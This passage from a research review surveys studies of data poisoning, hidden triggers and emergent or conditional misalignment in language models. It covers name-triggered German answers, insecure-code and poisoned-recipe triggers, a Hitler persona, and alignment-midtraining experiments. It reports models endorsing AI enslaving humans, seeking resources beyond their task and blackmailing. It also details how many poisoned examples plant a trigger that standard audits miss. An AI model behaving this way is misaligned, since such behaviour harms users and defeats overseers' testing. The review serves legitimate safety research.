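The first two terms measure how badly the credits fit the poisoned and clean examples. The last two are the penalty, which keeps the model close to where it started. The penalty is heavier on credit for the trigger because a network presumably represents a single name much more weakly than a whole task, so the name needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

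Without clean data, the task and the name always occur together, so only the sum of their credits affects the fit. Giving all the credit to the task incurs a penalty of 50, compared with 1,500 for giving it all to the name. The best solution gives 0.96 to the task and 0.03 to the name. An ordinary chat question contains no list of numbers, so the task's credit has no effect there, and the name's credit is too small to have a noticeable effect.

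Each clean example shows the task without the German influence, which makes credit to the task costly. With 1,000 clean examples, full credit to the task would cost 1,050 instead of 50. As n grows, the credit moves to the name:

| Clean examples | Credit to the task | Credit to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

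The general solution is

trigger credit = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qn))

where P is the number of poisoned examples, a and c are the penalties for the task and the trigger, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. However large n becomes, the trigger credit can't exceed 1/(1 + c/P), so a small number of poisoned examples limits the effect.

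The image classifier provides direct evidence for this account. After training without clean images of 0 to 4, it labeled 83.5% of new, unpatched images of those digits as 7. It had learned to associate the digits themselves with the label 7, as the regression would predict. Adding the clean images removed that association.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning works largely through a *steering vector*, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the model's internal activations. Clarke and colleagues also looked inside the language models, measuring how far two students had moved in the direction of German. Instructing the original model to answer in German shifts it by 736 units. A student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone had moved 100 units for Michael and 51 for other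 names, too little to show in its answers. A student trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones had moved 600 units for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

In these experiments, every example with the trigger was poisoned, so the within-context share was always 100% if the context is defined as "prompts from Michael". Adding clean data could not raise that share, but it changed which feature of the prompt the model treated as the context. A high within-context share therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has learned to act on that context, even when people can easily identify it.

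The regression fits the general pattern better than the details. It predicts that poisoned examples alone can move at most about 3% of the credit to the trigger, but Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, and with 200,000 it did so every time. For training sets of fixed size, the formula gives a peak at a poisoned share of √q/(1 + √q), or 50% when the tasks are identical. A peak at 30% would require q to be about 0.18, which seems low for two sets of nearly identical requests. Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

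### When clean data helps and when it doesn't

The effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts. They tried this in nine versions of the German experiment, and the rate was 0% in each, including some that had reached rates above 90% with the names.

The effect also requires enough poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on 400 poisoned ones. At the end of training, it answered in German an average of 18.0% of the time with 500 poisoned lists and 70.0% with 1,500. Gemma-3-4b-it needed a few thousand in a set of 30,000. Clean data thus matters when the number of poisoned lists is in a middle range. For Qwen3-8B, that range runs from about 500 to more than 100,000. The range for Gemma-3-4b-it is narrower and ends at around 50,000, where poisoned lists start to work without clean data.

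The clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, the rate of German answers fell to 0%. Replacing only half of them left some contrasting lists in the data, and the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers to the instructions.

In the bird experiment, the most effective contrast was giving James and Alice the modern names of the same birds. This produced the persona in 60.1% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Michael, compared with 39.8% for other Audubon names still in use. General instructions had no effect.

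For reward hacking, the difference between matching and other clean data was less clear. With the poisoned share fixed at 20%, the misalignment rate under the training prompt was 15.7% when the clean data came from matching tasks, 9.7% with Alpaca, 8.8% with coding instructions, 7.6% with science and logic questions, and 6.0% with school mathematics problems. Poisoned examples alone gave 6.7%, so some ordinary instruction data may supply part of the contrast.

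Too much clean data can reverse the gain when there are few poisoned examples. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. At 200,000, the average batch of 128 contained only about a third of a poisoned list, and Clarke and colleagues suggest that a batch needs roughly one. In support of this, 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists never worked with batches of 64 or fewer, but worked in some runs with larger batches. The rule is only approximate, because with 1,500 poisoned lists the highest rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists, when the average batch contained less than half a poisoned list.

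### Dependence on the training method

Subliminal learning is an extreme case of a small, consistent signal amid large noise. Blank and colleagues found that the gradients from a teacher's data contain a weak but consistent component in the direction of the steering vector. Plain gradient descent fails to pass on the trait because a small fraction of the parameters have very large gradients, which overwhelm this component. Adam scales those gradients down. Clarke and colleagues likewise found no German answers with plain gradient descent. In the bird experiment, plain gradient descent produced a faint persona that appeared about as often for other prompts as for Michael. They acknowledge that these runs may have trained too little.

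Researchers disagree about how much the transfer depends on LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the transfer is strongest with an intermediate number of added parameters and disappears when all the original parameters are trainable. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models.

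Clarke and colleagues obtained a different result with Gemma-3-4b-it. In all nine of their full fine-tuning runs, the model learned to answer Michael in German, but in six it later lost the behaviour completely. It kept the behaviour in all nine comparable LoRA runs, though these used a learning rate five times as high, which could also explain the difference. The results suggest that a model can learn the trigger without LoRA but may not retain it.

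The bird and reward-hacking experiments also used LoRA. Only the image classifier shows the effect without LoRA or subliminal learning, and it is far simpler than a language model. Clarke and colleagues tested language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on datasets they built, and did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. How often the effect occurs in the training of leading models is therefore unknown.

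### Diluting and auditing bad data

Despite these results, diluting bad data with good can still work. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice without a trigger, and 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions lowered this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%.

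They then mixed 6,000 risky examples, each with a meaningless tag as its system prompt, with the same 30,000 ordinary instructions, untagged. The model gave misaligned answers to at most 3.6% of prompts without the tag, but to between 38.7% and 43.5% of prompts with it. This is *conditional misalignment*, bad behaviour that appears only on prompts resembling the bad training data. It isn't a case of homeopathic learning, because the risky advice had a strong effect on its own. But a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have concluded that dilution had worked.

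Whether dilution is safe thus depends partly on whether something sets the bad examples apart. Suppose a company buys conversations from several suppliers, and one supplier's assistant tends to recommend hiding mistakes from auditors. If only that supplier's conversations begin with a particular header, the contrast with good conversations from the other suppliers can teach a model to link the advice to the header. Clarke and colleagues raise a similar concern about training one model on the outputs of several specialised ones, where a specialist's subject area could become the trigger. They suggest removing or standardising templates and tags that identify a source before mixing the data, but haven't tested this. The runs without names support the idea, though the researchers knew which feature to remove in those runs, and a subject area can't be deleted from a dataset the way a name can.

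The case against auditing a dataset in isolation is stronger. An auditor would have found no German in the 5,000 poisoned lists, and no German answers from a model fine-tuned on them alone. A model fine-tuned on only the 970 reward-hacking examples would have looked almost harmless in a test for broader misalignment. A better test would train a model on the suspect data mixed with good answers to similar requests, then prompt it with and without the features that distinguish the suspect examples. Even a detail that all the training examples share can matter. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on number lists from a teacher that loved wolves, with Qwen's default system prompt in every example. In one configuration, the trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourites with that system prompt, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

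Removing suspect examples can also fail for reasons that inspecting examples one at a time would not reveal. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. Its unwanted traits included confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with those of a different teacher model removed these traits, but deleting the prompts did not. One possible reason is that the replacement answers taught the model something else, whereas deletion left similar signals in the remaining data. Engels and Nanda could not identify which examples carried the traits.

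## Fine-tuning on mixtures of harmful and harmless data

In most poisoning experiments, models learned roughly what the planted examples demonstrated, such as producing gibberish after a certain phrase. A few hundred bad examples would be more worrying if they changed how a model acts on subjects the examples never mention. Emergent misalignment is a change of this kind, and several groups have mixed bad examples with good ones to find out how large the bad share has to be to cause it.

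### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow lesson

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no mention of it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers contained the claim that AI should enslave humans, and others contained dangerous or illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time after fine-tuning.

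Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself.

The figure of 20% depends on the choice of questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original study chose its eight questions because they drew interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but insecure code consistently misaligned only two of the 12 open models they tested, the large chat models Qwen3-235B (235 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion). Results from mixtures that contain insecure code may therefore not carry over to smaller models.

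Fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligned all 12 models, so this objection is weaker for experiments with medical data. However, the test included questions about harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of reckless medical advice. Part of the measured misalignment may therefore be the trained behaviour itself rather than a spread to new subjects.

Misalignment also depends on how long a model is trained. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models at intervals during fine-tuning on insecure code and found that misalignment appeared late. At the last checkpoint before it appeared, the models had learned 93% of the coding behaviour on average, so stopping there would have avoided misalignment with little loss of the coding behaviour. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because in a 32-billion-parameter model the coding behaviour was still improving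 after misaligned answers had started to become more likely. Early stopping did fail with medical advice, where misalignment appeared after about 39% of the task learning and stopping before that point always meant losing more than a tenth of the task performance.

### Good and bad answers in the same field

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied how many were bad. One series mixed secure with insecure code, and the other mixed correct with subtly incorrect health advice. They asked each model 44 questions and counted only answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, a stricter rule than the original study used.

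Fine-tuning on health advice misaligned the model once 25% of the examples (1,500) were incorrect. Fine-tuning on code misaligned it only mildly, and only once 75% of the examples (4,500) were bad. Both counts are far higher than the 250 documents that led to gibberish when included in pretraining, but here every good example contradicts the bad ones. Wang and colleagues don't treat 25% as a safe limit, because poisoning studies have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

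It is unclear why code and health advice differ so much. Insecure code produced less misalignment than bad advice even when the training data contained no good examples. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way they generated the data and to the fine-tuned model's tendency to answer questions with code, which the grader did not count as misaligned. They also found that subtly incorrect advice misaligned models slightly more than obviously incorrect advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The share of bad examples is therefore only a rough measure of how strong the harmful signal is. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which estimates how much individual training examples contribute to emergent misalignment, concludes that sorting examples into benign and malign is too simple.

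Wang and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks it down into a large number of components called features. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise. One was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising its activity in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and lowering it in misaligned models made such answers rarer.

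Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, including bad ones. Strengthening a bad character makes the incorrect answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, which lowers the loss. But that character also has opinions and habits that don't appear in the fine-tuning data.

In both series of mixtures, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the examples (300 of 6,000) were bad, though the misalignment score was still zero. A small share of bad examples can therefore change a model internally before the change is large enough to appear in its answers to a few dozen questions.

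### Insecure code among ordinary chat

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, diluted the original insecure code with a different kind of harmless data: everyday requests for help, with answers written by GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on various mixtures, then asked the eight questions in the standard way, with no system prompt, and again with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string (a piece of text inside a program).

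| Share of insecure code | Prompt | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mixtures up to 90% | Standard | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 20% | Coding | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Coding | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Including ordinary chat as a tenth of the data removed nearly all the misalignment on the standard questions. But with the coding prompt, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points.

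This is roughly the result to expect if the strength of a behaviour depends on its share of the training examples from the same context. In every mixture, all the coding examples were insecure and all the chat examples were good. A standard question resembles the chat examples, while a question with the coding prompt resembles the coding examples. The overall share of insecure code still had some effect, especially on GPT-4.1, so this explanation is incomplete.

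Dubiński and colleagues found that this conditional misalignment is as broad as ordinary emergent misalignment. With the coding prompt, the models gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on subjects unrelated to programming. The prompt still led to misaligned answers when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. Other hints of programming, such as a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, also raised the rate of misaligned answers.

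DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved the same way, and did so again when bad security advice replaced the insecure code and the trigger was a request to explain things to a complete beginner. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed emergent misalignment from insecure code in models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, so their doubts mainly concern whether conditional misalignment from code also occurs in smaller models.

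On some questions, more harmful data led to fewer misaligned answers. When GPT-4o was given the coding prompt and offered a single wish, whatever the cost, its rate of misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. To check that this was not chance, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares (20%, 50% and 90%), and the confidence intervals at the peak and the low point did not overlap. On other questions, misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share. Dubiński and colleagues don't explain these differences. Clean data may sometimes strengthen the link between a trigger and a behaviour, as Clarke and colleagues found with number lists, but this experiment did not test that.

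### Poisonous fish recipes and 90 facts about Hitler

In the mixtures of code and chat, the good and bad examples looked nothing alike. Dubiński and colleagues also built a dataset in which both kinds were recipes. The fish and seafood recipes contained a poisonous ingredient or another clear danger, while the rest were safe. They then asked the eight general questions in their usual form and in versions that mentioned fish or the sea.

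When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. The rate was 1.4% for a question about guests at a seafood dinner party, which is only one or two of 100 answers. The matching questions without fish or sea produced no misaligned answers. GPT-4.1's misaligned answers were less confined to questions about fish or the sea, and it gave some to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

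Far fewer examples can be enough if something sets them apart. An earlier dataset combined 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography. An answer such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer is harmless in itself. The 90 questions, which made up 2.9% of the data, also asked for the answer in an unusual format. After seven epochs of training on this data, GPT-4.1 still behaved normally on prompts without the format. Dubiński and colleagues found that when prompts asked for the format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the general questions.

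Developers may find it hard to guess which prompts to test. In another version of the Hitler experiment, which used inoculation prompting, every training example had a system prompt telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the models trained this way rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but did so almost every time with the training prompt. Some also did so often when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. The results varied greatly between training runs.

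Similarly, insecure code that users had requested for teaching seemed to be harmless training data in the original study. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on this data, and 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the test questions included a remark about preparing class materials. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

### Smaller shares and tests of honesty

Other researchers tested for dishonesty and found that small shares of misaligned data can affect a model even without a special prompt. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes an experiment that added misaligned medical answers to two common sets of general instructions at varying ratios. The experiment tested whether the resulting models would lie in high-stakes situations and compared them with a control trained only on the general instructions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports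 that misaligned samples cause substantial dishonesty even when they make up only 1% to 5% of an otherwise clean instruction set. Reducing the misaligned share from 50% improved honesty only slightly.

These results seem to contradict the near-zero rates that Dubiński and colleagues measured on standard questions. One likely reason is that the tests measure different things. A model may become less truthful without praising dictators or telling users to commit crimes. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code made models less truthful in 13 training runs but misaligned on their general test in only seven. Reducing the share of bad examples may also have had little effect because few of the clean examples contradicted them.

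Rates from different studies are difficult to compare. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers several times, changing only the judge model and how they treated borderline scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless but unusual data, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and about 5% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A low rate in a single model may therefore have little to do with harmful training data. These problems matter less when a study uses the same judge to compare several doses of harmful data or two versions of a prompt.

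### Correct and harmful answers to the same questions

Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the usual eight questions are too few to detect small changes in a single model. Asking each question 100 times doesn't help much, because answers to the same question tend to be similar. Even if the answers were independent, distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would take about 4,000 answers from each model.

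Kaplan wrote 30 scenarios, each phrased in six ways, to test whether a model turns down opportunities to gain more resources, access or influence than its task needs. Other questions tested whether the model would accept being stopped or modified, and whether it refused harmful requests. Kaplan mainly tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters that can reason in writing before it answers.

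The training data consisted of 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. For a dose of 25%, Kaplan used the harmful answers for 1,500 of the questions and the correct answers for the rest. The questions and the amount of training were therefore the same at every dose.

This is a different test from adding unrelated data. Suppose that 1,200 of 6,000 conversations advise employees to hide mistakes from an auditor. If the other 4,800 are about cooking, the model has only one kind of example to learn from when an auditor comes up. If the other 4,800 advise employees to own up, four out of five auditor conversations oppose the bad advice. The count is 1,200 and the overall share is 20% in both cases. The fine-tuning experiments differ in the same way:

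| Experiment | Harmless examples | Within-context share when 20% of all examples are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, code | Secure code | 20% of coding answers |
| Dubiński and colleagues, code | Ordinary chat | 100% of coding answers |
| Dubiński and colleagues, recipes | Safe recipes without fish | 100% of fish recipes, 20% of all recipes |
| Kaplan | Correct answers to the same medical questions | 20% of medical answers |

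Kaplan's questions contain no cue like the word "fish" to indicate that the answer will be harmful. The model can memorise individual questions, but it has no simple trigger to learn. The design is a good test of what happens when examples contradict one another. Because the dataset has a fixed size, the design can't separate the effect of the number of harmful answers from the effect of their proportion, and it doesn't show what the same number would do among a million recipes.

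The next table shows the results for Qwen with reasoning on and off. The first two rows show the percentage-point change in how often the model turned down extra resources or influence, compared with the same model trained only on correct answers. The last two rows show how often it gave harmful answers to medical questions not in the training data.

| | 25% harmful | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
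| Change in self-interest test, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in self-interest test, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Kaplan could detect changes of about 3 points or more in the self-interest test, and found none until 90% of the answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same models became steadily more self-interested as the share of harmful answers rose, though the change at 25% was too small to distinguish from chance with 30 scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before it answers, shifted by 19 points when 75% of the answers were harmful and by 31 points when all of them were.

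If the model matched the frequencies in its training data, as the log-loss argument predicts, it would give harmful medical answers at a rate equal to the dose. The rates with reasoning off are lower, partly because the model that labelled the answers marked only 77% of known harmful ones as harmful. Dividing by 0.77 to correct for this gives rates of about 10%, 32%, 55%, 66% and 70%. After training on only harmful answers, Qwen still answered safely about 30% of the time, so two passes over 6,000 examples apparently did not fully override what it had learned before. In mixtures, the sampling setting may lower the rate further, because it favours answers that are already more probable.

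The experiment leaves the effect of very small doses uncertain. With reasoning on, doses of 1%, 5% and 7.5% made no difference, but neither did 75%. With reasoning off, results are reported only from 25% up. Kaplan also measured how far the models had moved internally in directions associated with traits such as power-seeking. Movement in the power-seeking direction was almost zero at 7.5% (450 harmful answers) and about a fifth of its full size at 25%. This differs from the early rise of the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, though the models and internal measures are not the same.

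Such internal measurements need to be compared with those from a model trained only on the harmless data. Training on correct medical advice alone moved the power-seeking measure about twice as far as adding harmful answers to the training data did, but it did not make the model behave more self-interestedly. It also reduced Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests, which, with reasoning off, was 31 percentage points lower than before any fine-tuning. A study that compared a model trained on a mixture only with the original model would wrongly attribute that drop to the harmful examples.

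### How reasoning conceals the change

A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the shift. In a separate run with 75% harmful answers, results on the self-interest test changed by 21 points without reasoning, but by only 5 points when Qwen could reason for up to 256 tokens, about a paragraph or two. That limit usually cut the reasoning off before it finished. With 100% harmful answers, the same amount of reasoning removed only about half the shift.

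The model didn't seem to be concealing bad plans. At a dose of 75%, Kaplan found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in only six of 349 cases. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Another is that reasoning allows the model's earlier safety training to take effect.

To separate these explanations, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with rows of dots or a meaningless repeated sentence. At 75%, the shift was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with this filler and 5 with real reasoning. The content of the reasoning seems to matter, but part of the effect may come from having a reasoning phase at all. The evidence that filler has an effect is weak, since only one of four comparisons showed a clear difference from no reasoning.

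Switching reasoning off can thus work like a trigger. If the training examples contain no reasoning, that is one of the features they share, and the bad behaviour is strongest when the model also answers without reasoning. An operator who switches reasoning off to save money could see behaviour that did not appear in tests with reasoning on. Kaplan suggests testing this explanation by adding reasoning to the training answers and checking whether the bad behaviour then appears with reasoning on. Both models in the study are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

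### How much good data reverses the effect

Wang and colleagues also took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports that 120 secure examples reduced misalignment to 0%. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to coding, reduced it to 0.5%, but the model trained on that advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

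Training on 120 good examples can undo the effect of 6,000 bad ones because some examples change the model more than others. Under the log loss, good examples change the model most when it assigns high probability to bad answers. The good examples also come last, so no later bad examples counteract them.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to doubt such quick reversals. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again.

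This finding matters most for the result with 120 examples, because a difference in length or style between good and bad answers could have helped there too. Rao and colleagues used a different model and different data, so their finding doesn't show that this happened. It matters less for the experiments with coding prompts or with reasoning on and off, where the same fine-tuned model gives different answers depending only on how someone uses it.

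Dubiński and colleagues tested whether good data also removes conditional misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary chat. After 10,000 chat examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, about ten of 2,400 answers (0.41%) were misaligned, compared with none for the original model, so the good data had removed nearly all the misalignment there as well. DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave some misaligned answers with the coding prompt after about 43,000 good examples.

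More misalignment can remain after realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and became broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the models acted as agents.

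## Experiments that add a small share of safety data

A few hundred bad examples can change a model's behavior well beyond the subject of those examples, and about a hundred good ones sometimes seem to undo the change. Because developers would rather prevent the damage, several groups have added safety data to ordinary training to find out how much it takes and how broadly it affects behavior.

### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

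Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For two of the models, about 1% of the text at each stage consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The documents resembled news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts or film plots. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. Both sets of documents explained why the AI system had rejected the alternative.

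The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can pass on its developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to its own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions drawn from blog posts, podcasts and similar material on AI safety. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned answer at these rates:

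| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Most AI-related text removed, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 4% | 4% |

A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model had only a slight preference for good behaviour. It also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position, which pulls the score toward 50% because every question appeared in both orders. The good documents gave the model a clear preference for good behaviour, while the bad ones left it close to chance.

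Tice and colleagues removed AI-related text using a list of terms that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including many harmless ones about machine learning. Adding 1% of good documents worked much better than removing the flagged documents. Doing both helped a little more, but most of the extra benefit disappeared after post-training.

The signal was more concentrated than its overall share of 1% suggests. Each of the 2,671 questions had about 2,800 matching documents, 11 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model write gibberish. Ordinary web text probably contains very little about how an AI system should choose its successor's goals, so the within-context share, meaning the proportion of text on that choice that favoured the same answer, was probably close to 100%.

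The textbook results show that the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions, but the textbook questions cover similar risks, such as deception and power-seeking, in the same two-answer format. The effect was weaker on measures less closely related to the documents. General personality traits such as openness and extraversion barely changed. The good documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment, which appeared in all four main models after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

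Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories made up 1% to 2% of the midtraining data but worked far less well than the documents about dilemmas. This may be because many of the tokens in stories describe plot and scenery, or because models of this size can't generalise from kindness in everyday settings to high-stakes choices.

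### Late documents and later training

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Further fine-tuning on about 730 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions didn't erase the difference. Training on the good documents lowered average scores on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

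Adding these documents may help less when the training procedure is stronger. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, open models of similar size from another developer, were not trained on them and gave misaligned answers 8% and 13% of the time under the same instruction.

Tice and colleagues also varied when the synthetic documents appeared. In one version they appeared only in midtraining, and in another only in an extra billion tokens of training after that, half of which were synthetic. These are the rates of misaligned answers on the questions with matching documents:

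| When the documents appeared | Good documents, before post-training | Good documents, after | Bad documents, before | Bad documents, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| Final billion tokens | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

The final-stage documents had the largest effect before post-training, even though they came to only 500 million tokens, about 0.09% of all the text and less than a tenth of the amount in the first row. They had the advantage of being concentrated in a short stage with little training after it.

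The late method is also much cheaper for a developer because it works on an existing model. But its extra advantage did not last through post-training, after which the model given good documents late did about as well as the one trained on them throughout.

Surprisingly, a model trained on the bad documents throughout was *less* misaligned after post-training than the ordinary model, at 21% compared with 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to suppress in post-training. They trained each version only once, so the result could be partly due to chance.

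### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Researchers fine-tuned one copy of the pretrained model on 230,000 good documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on as many bad ones, and gave a third copy neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

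On the two-answer questions, the copy with good documents did best and the copy with bad documents did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

The copies trained on good and bad documents scored similarly on five of seven chat tests. The copy trained on good documents did better in a blackmail scenario, while the other did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the models acted as agents, such as coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

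Copies trained on either kind of document scored at least as well in chat as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, whether the AI systems in it behave well or badly. This might also help explain why the smaller model that had trained on bad documents throughout showed little misalignment.

The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

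| | 6.9-billion-parameter models | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 500 million tokens or more | 340 million tokens |
| Other text mixed in | At least half | None |
| Later training | Chat and preference data, some of it on safety | Reasoning tasks, none on safety |
| How the model answers | Directly | After written reasoning |
| Main tests | Two-answer questions | Two-answer questions, chat and agent tasks |

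The results conflict less than they first appear to. They point in the same direction on the test they share, and Tice and colleagues didn't test open conversation or agent tasks. All three copies of the reasoning model also chose the aligned answer much more often than the smaller models did, so they had less room to improve.

The amount of synthetic text is a weaker explanation, since 500 million tokens had a large effect on the smaller models. But OpenAI says 340 million may have been too few for its model.

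Written reasoning is a more likely cause. In Kaplan's experiments with harmful medical answers, even brief reasoning hid most of the change in behaviour. OpenAI's models reasoned before every answer or action, so the documents may have changed tendencies that the tests could not detect. Repeating the tests with reasoning switched off would help determine whether this happened.

Reinforcement learning may also weaken the effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a task in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Their midtraining documents described AI dispatchers that followed a charter for sharing out work fairly, regardless of price. The models then trained on assignments where the choice that followed the charter was also the cheapest, so either motive could explain the correct answers.

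The test used assignments where the two motives conflicted. After supervised fine-tuning, the charter documents raised one model's rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points over a control. After reinforcement learning without reasoning, the gain was only 8 points. Reinforcement learning with reasoning, which is closer to OpenAI's setup, reduced the gain only slightly. The model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still picked the cheapest crew.

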